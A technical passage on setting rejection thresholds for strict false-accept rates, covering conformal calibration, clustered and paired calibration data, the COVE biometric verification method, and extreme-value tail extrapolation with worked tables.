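*Testing for Outliers with Conformal P-Values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two kinds of guarantee. A *marginal* guarantee describes the average over many researchers, each with their own calibration set. A *calibration-conditional* guarantee holds for at least a share 1 − δ of those researchers, so each can have that much confidence that it holds for their own system. A manufacturer that calibrates thousands of devices separately may care mostly about the average. An operator with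 one threshold will probably want the conditional guarantee, which for an error rate of 1 in 10,000 raises the number of calibration queries needed from 9,999 to about 30,000.

An unlucky calibration set affects every later query, which matters when an analyst combines evidence from many inputs. Bates and colleagues calculate this effect for Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values and decide whether a batch contains any outlier. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 20.5% of the time. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least about 72%. Bates and colleagues give a correction for Fisher's test and also construct p-values that satisfy the conditional guarantee at every level simultaneously.

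### Known data control the other error

Most conformal outlier tests calibrate on known data, including the one by Bates and colleagues. Their p-value for an input x is

(1 + number of known calibration inputs scoring no higher than x) / (n + 1).

A small value means x looks unusual among known inputs, so the test flags it. Like the 95% rule in benchmarks, the test limits only the false-reject rate. In the example with normal scores, limiting false rejections to 1 in 10,000 known inputs puts the threshold at 0.28, which lets 39% of unknown inputs pass.

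To control false accepts, the operator has to swap the roles of known and unknown queries. The null hypothesis becomes that the query is unknown, the calibration set contains unknown queries, and the system accepts a query only when its score would be unusual for an unknown one. The mathematics is unchanged, but suitable data are harder to get. If the calibration set consists of surrogate unknowns, the guarantee applies to later unknown queries only if they are exchangeable with those surrogates.

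The size of the calibration set also matters for tests of known data. *A Closer Look at Generalized BH Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Wu and Liu, 2025) analyses a rule that tests many inputs together. Given the calibration set, the rule's expected true positive rate again follows a beta distribution, which depends on the target level and the size of the set. The rule tends to perform worse when the set is small.

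Benchmark results have the same weakness, because a finite test set can make a detector look better than it is. Novello and colleagues demonstrated the scatter by dividing about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and setting a nominal error rate of 10% on each. The true rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the beta distribution predicts. At that rate, the standard deviation is only about 3% of the rate itself. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, sets of the same size would produce a standard deviation as large as the rate.

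Novello and colleagues then recalculated OpenOOD results, replacing each measured false positive rate with an upper bound that holds simultaneously at all thresholds with 99% confidence. On small colour photographs with near unknowns, the AUROC fell from 87.68% to 86.56% for the softmax baseline and from 90.70% to 89.69% for a nearest-neighbour score, the best method in that comparison. Corrections of more than one point were common, although the leading methods on such benchmarks often differ by only a fraction of a point. A false positive in their work is a known input wrongly flagged as unknown, so the correction accounts for the limited number of known test inputs but not for the limited number of unknown ones.

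### Scores that share a source

The counts so far assume independent queries. In practice, 30,000 calibration queries might be ten photographs of each of 3,000 strangers, or passages from a few hundred documents. If one photograph of a stranger scores unusually high, the other nine may too.

Noonan measures the loss of information for calibration data that come in groups (*clusters*) of m scores each. What counts is whether scores from the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. Let ρ be the correlation between two such scores after replacing each by 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. The variance of the true error rate across calibration sets is then larger than for independent scores by the *design effect*,

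D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of scores by D gives an effective sample size. With ten photographs per stranger and ρ = 0.3, D is 3.7, so the 30,000 photographs are equivalent to about 8,100 independent ones.

The correlation of the raw scores is a poor substitute for ρ. Noonan used a model that predicts whether a question has an answer to score 11,873 reading-comprehension questions, grouped by the paragraph they refer to. Within paragraphs, the correlation of the raw scores was about zero (−0.003). After thresholding at the 90th percentile, it was 0.064, well above the values for shuffled groups.

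The effective size also changes with the threshold. In another of Noonan's examples, a model that finds names scores sentences from a news corpus. He sampled whole documents, drawing about 1,000 sentences at a time. With the threshold at the median, these sentences carried as much information as 217 independent ones. The equivalent number was 485 at the 90th percentile and 621 at the 95th.

The theorem covers a fixed level, and Noonan warns against extending it to levels that approach one as the sample grows, so the trend does not establish that clustering stops mattering at 1 in 10,000. For normally distributed scores that are not perfectly correlated, ρ falls to zero in the extreme tail. For other distributions it can settle at a positive value, so high scores still occur in groups however high the threshold is. Measuring ρ directly at 1 in 10,000 would require enough false accepts to see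 how often two share a source, and a calibration set of ordinary size contains almost none.

Noonan also gives a bound that holds for any dependence within clusters, but it is far too loose for strict error rates. For a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, it needs about 150 million clusters, because its safety margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of clusters and does not depend on how rare the errors are.

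A simpler approach is to count sources instead of queries. Suppose 30,000 strangers each supply ten photographs, and none of the 300,000 photographs passes. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 strangers would have any of their ten photographs pass. The share of photographs that pass cannot be higher than that, however much the results for one person's photographs depend on each other. With 3,000 strangers, the bound rises to 1 in 1,000.

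This assumes that each source supplies equally many queries. If some supply far more than others, the operator must decide whether the rate should describe a random query or a random source. Noonan compared the two weightings in data on the reasoning steps of language models, where each question had 8 to 135 rows. For one cut-off, 10.9% of rows were above it when every row counted equally, and 15.9% when every question counted equally.

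### Pairs that share identities

If few strangers are available, an operator can compare labelled identities with one another instead. One image of each of m identities gives m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 identities. For a target FMR of 1 in 100,000, about five of these pairs should score above the right threshold, which seems to be enough to set it.

However, every identity appears in m − 1 of the pairs. A *hub*, meaning an identity that resembles many others, can raise hundreds of scores at once. Let h be the false match rate of one particular identity against all others, α the average of h, and ζ the variance of h across identities. Khazem gives the variance of the measured FMR, a result that goes back to Hoeffding in 1948:

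[4(m − 2)ζ + 2α(1 − α)] / [m(m − 1)].

If all identities had the same h, ζ would be zero and the formula would reduce to the variance for independent pairs. Otherwise the term with ζ eventually dominates, and it shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, even though the number of pairs grows with m². Dividing by the variance for independent pairs gives the design effect for pairs,

D = 1 + 2(m − 2)κα / (1 − α), where κ = ζ/α².

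Khazem calls κ the zoo index, after the "biometric zoo", in which people who match many others are called wolves. In the earlier example where 1% of strangers cause all the false matches, κ is 99. Khazem measured κ for eight combinations of image collection and network. The values were between 0.4 and 3 at an FMR of 1 in 100, and between 4.9 and 76 at 1 in 10,000, so differences between identities matter more in the tail. The table uses the lowest and highest values at 1 in 10,000.

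| Identities | Pairs | Equivalent independent pairs, κ = 4.9 | Equivalent independent pairs, κ = 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 253,000 | 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 4.6 million | 327,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 50 million | 3.3 million |

At the higher value, using ten times as many identities gives only about ten times as much information, even though the number of pairs grows a hundredfold.

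### What hubs rule out

A calibration set may contain no hubs, in which case its scores provide no evidence that hubs exist. Khazem uses this to derive a limit on every threshold computed from calibration data alone.

The setting is *verification*, where the system decides whether two images, a probe and a reference, show the same identity. Calibration uses one image each of m identities, and a false-accept test uses two further identities. Suppose that a hub would score at least c against a share ρ of the population, and that a rule must keep its average false-accept rate at or below α for every population, with or without hubs. When the calibration set contains no hub, the probability that the rule sets its threshold at or below c is at most

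(m + 2)α / (2ρ).

The proof uses a population sample in which exactly one of the m + 2 images, at a random position, is a hub. With probability 2/(m + 2), the hub is the probe or the reference. The calibration set then contains no hub, so the rule picks its threshold as it would if there were no hubs at all. If that threshold is at or below c, the system falsely accepts the pair with probability at least ρ. The overall false-accept rate is at least ρ × 2/(m + 2) × P(threshold ≤ c). This rate must not exceed α, and rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

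With 1,000 identities, a target of 1 in 100,000 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 1%, so a rule that is safe for every population must keep its threshold above the hub's level in at least 99% of hub-free calibration sets. The usual method takes a quantile over all 499,500 pairs, which sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score and makes no allowance for an unseen hub. If being a hub is a property of the identity, extra images of the same identities do not loosen the bound.

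The theorem describes the worst case, so it is less clear how much this limits real systems. As a rough guide to ρ, Khazem searched for the direction in embedding space that is close to the largest share of images, with "close" defined by the similarity threshold that gives an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The largest shares were 0.4% to 3.2%. With ρ in that range, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only for calibration sets smaller than about 90 to 640 identities. However, the search covered only some candidate directions, and Khazem does not treat the result as an estimate of the theorem's ρ.

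One way to satisfy the theorem is to use each identity in only one pair. The m/2 disjoint pairs are exchangeable with the pair under test, so split conformal calibration applies, but a target of 1 in a million takes about two million identities. Khazem also proves that a threshold set from all pairs is safe if it leaves enough room for the worst case, but this takes about four million identities.

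### Ranking the new pair among the old ones

Khazem's alternative, called COVE, also uses the new pair's similarity to the calibration identities. The steps are:

1. Score all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of calibration images and sort the scores. This happens once.
2. For a new probe and reference, compute their score s.
3. Count the calibration pairs that score at least s.
4. Compare the probe with every calibration image, do the same with the reference, and count how many of these 2m scores are at least s.
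5. Add the two counts and 1 to get the rank R.
6. Accept the pair if R ≤ αN, where N = (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 is the number of pairs that m + 2 images can form.

If the probe and reference belong to two different identities, and all m + 2 identities are exchangeable, then the new pair is equally likely to hold any position among the N pairs. At most k pairs can have a rank of k or better, so the false-accept rate is at most α. This bound holds however strongly the pairs depend on one another.

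With 1,000 identities and a target of 1 in 100,000, N is 501,501 and R may be at most 5. A hub used as a probe scores high against many calibration images in step 4, so R exceeds 5 and the procedure rejects the probe. For almost any particular probe, including a hub, the false-accept rate is at most (m + 2)α/2, or 0.5% in this example. That is 500 times the target, but with a fixed threshold the only upper bound is ρ itself.

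COVE can first accept when N reaches 1/α. The table compares the approximate number of identities each method needs before it can accept anything.

| Method | Guarantee | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint pairs, Clopper-Pearson | 95% of calibration sets | 60,000 | 6 million |
| All pairs, worst-case margin | on average | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Disjoint pairs, split conformal | on average | 20,000 | 2 million |
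| COVE | on average | 140 | 1,400 |

The score has to be symmetric, so that swapping the probe and reference doesn't change it. Computer arithmetic can break this symmetry because the order of additions affects rounding, so Khazem first rounds the embeddings to integers. With 1,000 identities, comparing each new pair with the stored calibration embeddings adds only 0.7 microseconds per pair when a graphics processor handles many pairs at once.

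### How COVE and the usual recipes performed

Khazem tested these rules on six image collections of everyday objects, products for sale, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks, using eight pretrained networks that he left unchanged. For each configuration he drew 200 or 500 calibration sets and tested each one on 500,000 pairs of different identities and 20,000 pairs of the same identity, at target false-accept rates from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million.

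Across 903 comparisons, the median ratio of COVE's average false-accept rate to its guaranteed level was 1.001, and no deviation was statistically significant. This confirms the proof and the code more than the assumption that calibration and test identities are exchangeable, because Khazem ensured exchangeability by drawing both at random from the same pool.

The recipes that treat pairs as independent did worse under the same favourable conditions. The plain quantile over all pairs overshot its target by more than 10% in 36% of the cases where at least one pair should exceed the threshold, and reached 2.87 times the target in the worst case. A Clopper-Pearson bound over all pairs should fail in 5% of calibration sets, but its median failure rate was 8% with 30 identities or fewer and 42% with 3,000 or more, and its highest was 55%. The failure rate rises with more data because the design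 effect, which the bound ignores, grows with m.

Without step 4, COVE ranks the new pair only among the calibration pairs, and its false-accept rate reached as much as 1.61 times the target. A bootstrap that resamples whole identities had a median failure rate of 6% (20% at worst), against a nominal 5%, when at least ten calibration pairs were expected to exceed the threshold. When fewer than one was expected to exceed it, the median failure rate was 99%, because resampling cannot produce scores higher than those in the data.

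Khazem compared COVE with an "oracle", a single threshold computed from 50 million pairs that no operator would have. In 374 cases where both safe calibration-only rules with an average guarantee rejected everything, COVE accepted a median of 100% as many genuine pairs as the oracle, and at least 83% as many in every case. The table shows four of the settings, and its last column gives the plain quantile's false-accept rate as a multiple of the target.

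| Collection and network | Identities | Target | Genuine pairs accepted, COVE | Genuine pairs accepted, oracle | Plain quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, CLIP | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 8.0% | 1.3 |
| Objects, DINOv2 | 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 27.0% | 28.6% | 1.1 |
| Products, CLIP | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.9% | 5.3% | 1.8 |
| Products, DINOv2 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 1.1 |

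The percentages are low for the oracle too, so the main obstacle here is that these general-purpose networks separate identities poorly. A better score can help more than better calibration. Khazem also tried penalising hubs by subtracting from each pair's similarity the two images' average similarity to their ten nearest neighbours in a separate set of identities. For products with CLIP, this raised the share of genuine pairs accepted from 5.8% to 22% under the same false-accept guarantee. It lowered the share in 24% of all configurations with such a set, so whether to use it needs checking on separate data.

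The guarantee failed when Khazem calibrated on six product categories and tested on the other six, so that identities were no longer exchangeable. COVE's false-accept rate ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times its guaranteed level, depending on the network, the number of identities and the target. The median was 1.47 times the level with ResNet-50 and 0.40 times with DINOv2, so the shift can make a system either too lax or too strict.

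COVE's guarantee is marginal, like that of split conformal calibration, so it holds on average over calibration sets. When the false-accept rate was measured for individual calibration sets, it exceeded the target level in a median of 46% of draws. A guarantee that holds conditional on the calibration set remains an open problem. COVE's guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate look-alikes, and Khazem did not test faces.

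COVE also decides single comparisons, not gallery searches, though in principle the union bound can turn a rate per comparison into a limit on the rate per search. If the enrolled references are exchangeable with the calibration identities, an operator with 1,000 references could run each comparison at 1 in 10 million and keep the rate per search below 1 in 10,000. That would take about 4,500 calibration identities, compared with 9,999 strangers for split conformal calibration on the measured maxima. A gallery of a million would take about 141,000 identities, but still only 9,999 strangers. At this target, calibrating on pairs takes fewer people than calibrating on measured maxima only if the gallery has fewer than about 5,000 entries.

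## How does tail extrapolation set a threshold beyond the calibration data?

Suppose an operator has the maximum scores of 10,000 unknown queries and wants a false-accept rate of 1 in 100,000. Split conformal calibration needs 99,999 queries for that, so with 10,000 it rejects every input. A usable threshold at this rate requires an assumption about how often unknown queries score higher than any observed so far.

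One option is to model the whole score distribution. *A Framework for Improving the Performance of Verification Algorithms* (Arandelović, 2014) does this for faces. It argues that setting a threshold from the data alone is ill-conditioned at low false-positive rates, because nearly all comparisons lie far from the threshold and provide little information about where it should be. The paper's model treats faces as points drawn from a normal distribution in 15 to 22 dimensions, which implies a particular distribution of distances for each enrolled person. Daugman's binomial model of iris distances also covers the whole distribution. Ordinary scores dominate the fit of such models, so a model can match the middle of the distribution closely and still be wrong about the tail.

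Extreme value theory uses only the highest scores. It relies on two limit theorems, which show that the tails of very different distributions come to resemble one family of curves.

### Two limit theorems

The first theorem is about maxima. Draw n independent scores from one distribution and keep the highest. If the distribution of that highest score settles down as n grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, its limit belongs to the *generalized extreme value* family:

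P(highest score ≤ x) ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ is the location, s the scale and ξ the shape. Gruffaz and colleagues compare the theorem to the central limit theorem, which plays the same role for averages. They note that convergence is harder to establish for maxima, but that it holds for many distributions, including the normal, log-normal and exponential.

The second theorem is about *excesses*. Pick a high tail cut-off u and, for each score S above it, record the excess S − u. Under the same condition, as u rises towards the upper limit of the scores,

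P(S − u > y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), with scale σ and the same shape ξ as in the first theorem. If ξ is negative, scores cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit.

To apply the first theorem, an operator would divide the queries into blocks and keep one score from each. The second makes use of every score above u, so it wastes less data. In both cases the "score" can be a query's maximum over the whole gallery. The maxima of different queries still have to be independent. (OpenMax, an open-set classifier, and its successors use fits of this kind inside the classifier.)

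### From calibration scores to a threshold

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run n unknown queries against the real gallery or class list, and record each query's maximum score.
2. Choose a tail cut-off u. Let k be the number of maximum scores above it, and ζ = k/n their share.
3. Fit σ and ξ to the k excesses, usually by maximum likelihood.
4. Solve for the threshold t at which the fitted false-accept rate equals the target α.
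5. Attach an interval to t, and consider using its upper end.
6. Check the fit on unknown queries that played no part in steps 1 to 5.

For step 4, the fitted false-accept rate at t is ζ × [1 + ξ(t − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to α and rearranging gives

t = u + (σ/ξ)[(α/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1],

or t = u + σ ln(ζ/α) if ξ is zero.

The table shows how strongly the threshold depends on the shape ξ when u = 0.60, ζ = 0.02, σ = 0.03 and the target false-accept rate is 1 in 100,000. The last column gives the actual false-accept rate at each threshold if the true shape is zero.

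| Fitted shape ξ | Threshold t | Upper limit of scores | Real rate if the true ξ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.717 | 0.75 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0 | 0.828 | none | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.942 | none | 1 in 4.4 million |

An operator who fits ξ = −0.2 when the true value is zero accepts about 40 times as many unknown inputs as intended. Overestimating ξ keeps false accepts rare but can cause the system to reject most known inputs.

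A negative fitted shape is particularly risky at very low rates because it puts an upper limit on scores. With ξ = −0.2, the fitted probability of a score above 0.75 is exactly zero, so even a target of one in a trillion gives a threshold below 0.75. A single unknown query scoring 0.76 would refute the fit. Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026), in *permApprox*, address the same problem in permutation tests, where a fitted upper limit below the observed statistic produces a p-value of zero. They constrain the fit so that its upper limit exceeds that statistic by a safety margin. Someone setting a rejection threshold could similarly require the upper limit to exceed the highest unknown score on record, including scores from outside the calibration set, but too large a margin would make the threshold needlessly strict.

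When scores are bounded, a positive fitted shape can put the threshold above the highest possible score. A cosine similarity or a softmax probability cannot exceed 1, so the limiting shape of its tail cannot be positive, although the shape fitted to a finite sample may be. With ξ = 0.1 in the example, the fitted tail places 4 in a million unknown queries above 1. For a target of 1 in a million, the formula gives a threshold of 1.11, which rejects every query.

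The held-out check in step 6 can only cover rates that the held-out data can measure. With 10,000 further queries, the operator could use the fit to find the threshold for 1 in 1,000 and check that about ten queries pass. If the true shape is zero, a fit with ξ = −0.2 would let through about 21, which would be unlikely by chance. A fit with ξ = 0.1 would let through about six, which could plausibly be chance, so the check could miss that error. Even a correct count at 1 in 1,000 doesn't show how the tail behaves at rates a hundred times lower.

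### Choosing the tail cut-off

The GPD is exact only in the limit, so the rejection threshold depends on the cut-off u. A low cut-off includes ordinary scores that do not follow the GPD, which biases the extrapolation. A high cut-off leaves few excesses and makes the estimates noisy. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing u, which it calls the "threshold".

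Normally distributed scores illustrate the trade-off. Their tail has a limiting shape of zero, but Belzile and Davison note that it approaches this limit so slowly that fitted shapes are negative in practice. The table gives approximate figures for a target of 1 in 100,000, where the correct threshold is 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. The shape, threshold and real rate are calculated by matching a GPD to the exact mean and variance of the excesses, so they show the bias that would remain with unlimited data. The last column uses the standard large-sample formula for 10,000 queries.

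| Share of scores above u | Fitted ξ | Threshold | Real rate ÷ target | Standard error of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1,000 scores) | −0.16 | 3.91 | 4.6 | 0.17 |
| 2% (200 scores) | −0.11 | 4.17 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.5% (50 scores) | −0.08 | 4.24 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

When bias and noise are combined, the middle cut-off has the smallest typical error, at 0.33, compared with 0.39 and 0.44 for the other two. With a million queries, the noise would be ten times smaller and the highest cut-off would be best. For this reason, Belzile and Davison advise against keeping the same share of the data at every sample size. The share above u should fall as the sample grows, though at least 20 or so excesses must remain.

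Traditional methods for choosing u rely on a stability property. If excesses over u follow a GPD, so do excesses over any higher cut-off v, with the same ξ and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). Analysts therefore fit the GPD at many cut-offs and look for a range in which ξ stays roughly constant. They also plot the average excess against the cut-off, which should give a straight line. These plots are hard to read because neighbouring cut-offs share most of their data. A stable ξ also does not guarantee a good fit.

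Automatic procedures avoid the subjective reading, but none is satisfactory everywhere. Belzile and Davison ran a large simulation to estimate the 99.9th percentile, and many procedures returned the lowest available cut-off, the 80th percentile. Even an oracle procedure given the right answer usually selected a cut-off between the 87th and 90th percentiles. The methods that did reasonably well include one that gives more weight to the fit at the highest values and one that averages over several cut-offs. Many of the others assume that ξ is positive, so they are unsuitable for scores with an upper limit. Belzile and Davison conclude that there is usually no "correct" cut-off, because the transition from the bulk of a distribution to its tail is gradual.

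Their rainfall example suggests that the choice of u may matter little inside the data but a great deal beyond it. They analyse 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padua, collected over 139 years. One procedure gives a cut-off u of 13.6 mm and a shape of 0.08, and another gives 37.9 mm and 0.24. Their estimates of the level exceeded once a century are close, at 109.5 and 124.6 mm, but these are hardly extrapolations because the record is longer than a century. At a rate of one rainy day in a million, the threshold formula gives about 260 mm for the first fit and 570 mm for the second.

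### Estimation error and three kinds of interval

Even with a well-chosen cut-off, sampling error in ξ is large. Belzile and Davison give its large-sample standard error as (1 + ξ)/√k. In the worked example, 10,000 queries leave k = 200 excesses, so if the true shape is zero, the standard error is 0.07 and an estimate of −0.14 would not be unusual. The resulting standard error of the threshold is 0.048, and a 95% interval around 0.828 runs from 0.734 to 0.922. At the lower end, the real false-accept rate would be 23 times the target.

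These errors raise the average false-accept rate, because a threshold that is 0.048 too low multiplies the rate by about 5, while one that is 0.048 too high only divides it by about 5. If estimation errors are roughly normal and the tail is exponential, the average rate over calibration sets is about 3.6 times the target, even though the threshold is right on average. The upper end of an interval is therefore a safer choice than the estimate itself.

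Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, compare three ways to construct the interval:

- The *delta method* treats the error in t as normal and calculates its size from the curvature of the likelihood (how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters change). It is fast, but its intervals are symmetric, which is unrealistic because the data limit the threshold much less from above than from below. It also needs a matrix inversion that can fail in small samples.
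- The *bootstrap* resamples the data many times, refits the GPD each time, and reads the interval off the percentiles of the resulting thresholds. It always gives a finite answer, though its upper end can be too low.
- The *profile likelihood* tries one candidate threshold after another. For each, it finds the best-fitting σ and ξ that would produce that threshold, and it keeps the candidate if the fit is not significantly worse than the overall best. The interval can extend further upwards than downwards, and its upper end is usually the most cautious of the three. For very small targets the likelihood can become almost flat, and the software then has difficulty finding where the interval ends.

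### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche and colleagues use the upper end of such an interval to extend split conformal calibration to rates below 1/(n + 1). They work on regression, where a "score" measures how far an outcome exceeds its forecast, but their main result holds for any score. In the terms used here, the operator splits the target α into two parts, α₁ and α₂, that satisfy

1 − α ≤ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂).

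The operator then computes a 1 − α₂ confidence interval for the score that a share α₁ of unknown queries exceed, and uses the interval's upper end as the rejection threshold. If the interval has its stated confidence, the false-accept rate averaged over calibration sets is at most α.

With probability at least 1 − α₂, the upper end is at or above the true level. When it is, a new unknown query falls below it with probability at least 1 − α₁. The new query is independent of the calibration data, so the two probabilities multiply. For small targets, the condition amounts to α₁ + α₂ ≤ α, and a natural choice is α₁ = α₂ = α/2.

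The difficulty is that α₂ must be very small. A target of 1 in 100,000 requires an interval with 99.9995% confidence, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which a threshold from a failed interval accepts every unknown query. In practice, a failed interval usually misses by a little and the false-accept rate is somewhat above α₁, so the bound can be very loose. The table shows the thresholds for the worked example with 200 excesses, using the delta method and assuming that the true tail is exponential.

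| Aim | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Best estimate for 1 in 100,000 | 0.828 |
| Average rate of 1 in 100,000 over calibration sets | 0.866 |
| Rate below 1 in 100,000 in 95% of calibration sets | 0.907 |
| Threshold from the condition, with α₁ = α₂ | 1.11 |

If the score cannot exceed 1, the last threshold rejects everything. Splitting α differently lowers this threshold only to about 1.07. To bring it below 0.95, the operator would need about 1,400 excesses, or 69,000 queries. That is only about 30% fewer than the 99,999 queries that split conformal calibration needs without any assumption about the tail. The calibration-conditional guarantee in the third row requires only an ordinary 95% upper limit.

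None of the three methods is likely to be accurate at 99.9995% confidence either. The delta method and profile likelihood rely on large-sample approximations that are least accurate at such extreme confidence levels. A bootstrap would need about 400,000 resamples to expect even one estimate above the interval's upper end. The interval also reflects only sampling error, so if the cut-off is too low, more data narrows the interval around the wrong threshold.

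Pasche and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with calibration sets of 1,000, 3,163 and 10,000 scores and targets from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. They set u at the 95th percentile and repeated each setting 100 times. With heavy-tailed noise and ideal forecasts, the plain GPD estimate let too many outcomes through when samples were small and targets strict, as expected from the asymmetry above. The bootstrap and delta method were slightly too lax at the smallest targets, while the profile likelihood met the target on average in every setting. When a neural network supplied the forecasts, the profile likelihood slightly missed only the strictest target with the largest calibration set. With normal noise, all three methods were stricter than necessary.

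The profile likelihood often failed numerically in the hardest case, which had 1,000 scores, only 50 excesses and a target of 1 in 100,000. The software could not find the interval's upper end in 85% of repetitions. The failure rate was at most 2% with 3,163 scores and zero with 10,000. Pasche and colleagues recommend trying a slightly different cut-off or split, then using the bootstrap if that does not help. These simulations suggest that the method performs well on average, but 100 repetitions are too few to show whether an interval fails as rarely as the proof requires, once in 200,000 times.

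Their second test forecasts the flow of the river Aare at Bern one day ahead. They calibrated on ten years of daily data and tested on the next 38 years, giving the most weight to calibration scores from the same season. Ordinary conformal intervals were infinite at the two strictest levels. The GPD intervals were finite, and for all five forecasting models, the flow exceeded them on fewer days than the target allowed.

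At the strictest level, 1 in 10,000, only 1.4 exceedances were expected in the test period. An interval with exactly that exceedance rate would have a 25% chance of having none. Even if there were none, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2 in 10,000, and only if the days were independent. Pasche and colleagues also left out the data after 1999 because of a major shift in the distribution. They acknowledge that their method has no finite-sample guarantee, and that no method can have one beyond the range of the data without further assumptions.

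### A margin above the highest score

Gruffaz and colleagues start from the highest calibration score and add a margin. To apply their method here, treat unknown inputs as the class that the strict limit protects, in place of patients with cancer. Clearing a protected case then corresponds to accepting an unknown input, and the threshold is

t = highest unknown calibration score + Δ.

Some margin is necessary because the highest score in a sample is usually below the highest possible one. If n scores are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and θ, for example, the highest averages θn/(n + 1).

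The method assumes that ξ is zero or negative, because under a heavy tail the margin might have to be so large that the system would accept nothing. It works as follows:

1. Test whether the highest known score is significantly above the highest unknown score. If it isn't, set Δ to infinity, which rejects everything.
2. Take the K highest unknown scores, where K is about √n, and test whether ξ is zero or negative.
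3. If the test points to a negative ξ, estimate the upper limit of the unknown scores from the spacing between the high scores, and use it as the threshold.
4. Otherwise, let β be the average excess of the K highest scores over the next score down, and set Δ = β ln[1/(1 − Q)], where Q is a chosen confidence level.

In step 4, if the tail is exponential, each additional β in the threshold divides the false-accept rate by e, so Q = 0.9 reduces the rate at the highest score to a tenth and Q = 0.95 to a twentieth. The rate at the highest of 10,000 scores averages about 1 in 10,000, so Q = 0.9 would bring the average to about 1 in 100,000 if β were known exactly. Gruffaz and colleagues instead suggest Q ≈ 1 − 1/(K ln K), which for 10,000 scores divides the rate by about 460. This rule makes the error rate fall faster than 1/n, but it isn't designed to reach a rate the operator specifies.

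With probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, the supporting theorem bounds the error rate on the protected class by ε(n) × 4(1 + √(ln(2/δ₁)/2))². Here δ₂ is the chance that the estimated margin is too small, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n. With δ₁ = 5%, the factor multiplying ε(n) is about 22. The theorem gives no formula for ε(n), so it too cannot show that a particular threshold achieves an error rate of 1 in a million.

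The theorem also requires the error of the GPD approximation to shrink faster than the share of scores above u as u rises. Gruffaz and colleagues say that log-normal scores violate this condition. Normal scores do too, because the error of their exponential approximation shrinks only like 1/u², while the share of scores above u shrinks roughly like exp(−u²/2). Gruffaz and colleagues call their analysis an optimistic scenario and present the theorem mainly as motivation for the algorithm. In simulations with exponential and nearly exponential scores and samples of 25, 100 and 500, the simplified margin kept the error rate below 1/(n ln n) when Q was at least 0.9. For 500 scores, this bound is about 1 in 3,100.

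They then tested the method on four real data sets: credit card fraud, corruption among Brazilian officials, and two small cancer-screening studies. Some versions set separate limits for each feature and clear a case if any feature falls outside its limits. This gives a protected case several chances to be cleared, and these versions do not correct for that. The table shows averages per test fold for three of the data sets. The "no margin" rows use the most extreme protected case as the limit. The umbrella algorithm is the order-statistic method described earlier.

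| Data set | Method | Protected cases wrongly cleared | Other cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Margin, Q = 0.95 | 0.1 | 957 |
| Corruption | No margin | 1.6 | 1,744 |
| Corruption | Umbrella algorithm | 0.5 | 783 |
| Credit card fraud | Margin, Q = 0.1 | 0.2 | 4,919 |
| Credit card fraud | Umbrella algorithm | 0.7 | 12,196 |
| Cancer screening (117 patients) | Margin, Q = 0.95 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
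| Cancer screening (117 patients) | No margin | 1.6 | 12.6 |

The margin clearly reduces errors, but it also reduces the number of other cases cleared. Gruffaz and colleagues rank methods by the number of other cases cleared divided by the number of protected cases wrongly cleared, counting fewer than 0.1 errors as 0.1. On this measure, the version without margins or feature selection scored 24% to 72% lower than their standard version across the four data sets. On credit card fraud, however, the umbrella algorithm came close to their best version, and the gap was small compared with the variation between runs.

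These error rates are far from the strict range. The corruption data contain 428 protected cases, or about 86 per fold, so 0.1 errors per fold is an error rate of roughly 1 in 900. The experiments show that a margin helps when protected examples are scarce, but not that the extrapolation holds at 1 in 10,000. Because the threshold starts from a maximum, it is also sensitive to labelling errors. One enrolled person mistakenly included in the set of strangers could raise it enough to reject most genuine users.

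### Extrapolating from single comparisons

In biometrics, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024) sets out how to estimate false match rates from small sample sets by extrapolating with extreme value models, and how to record and report the results. It covers only single comparisons. It explicitly excludes false positive identification rates for one-to-many searches and false accept rates for whole verification transactions, which can include several attempts.

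An operator could still extrapolate the FMR and multiply it by the gallery size, as the union bound allows when the system scores each pair separately. But the operator would have to extrapolate much further than with the maximum score from each search. Suppose the gallery holds a million people and the target is one false accept per 100,000 searches. The FMR must then be 1 in 100 billion. Comparing 10,000 strangers with one another gives about 50 million pairs, so the operator must extrapolate to a rate 2,000 times lower than 1 in 50 million, with an interval that accounts for the same person appearing in many pairs. If the same strangers search the gallery, the operator has 10,000 maximum scores and needs a rate only ten times lower than 1 in 10,000.

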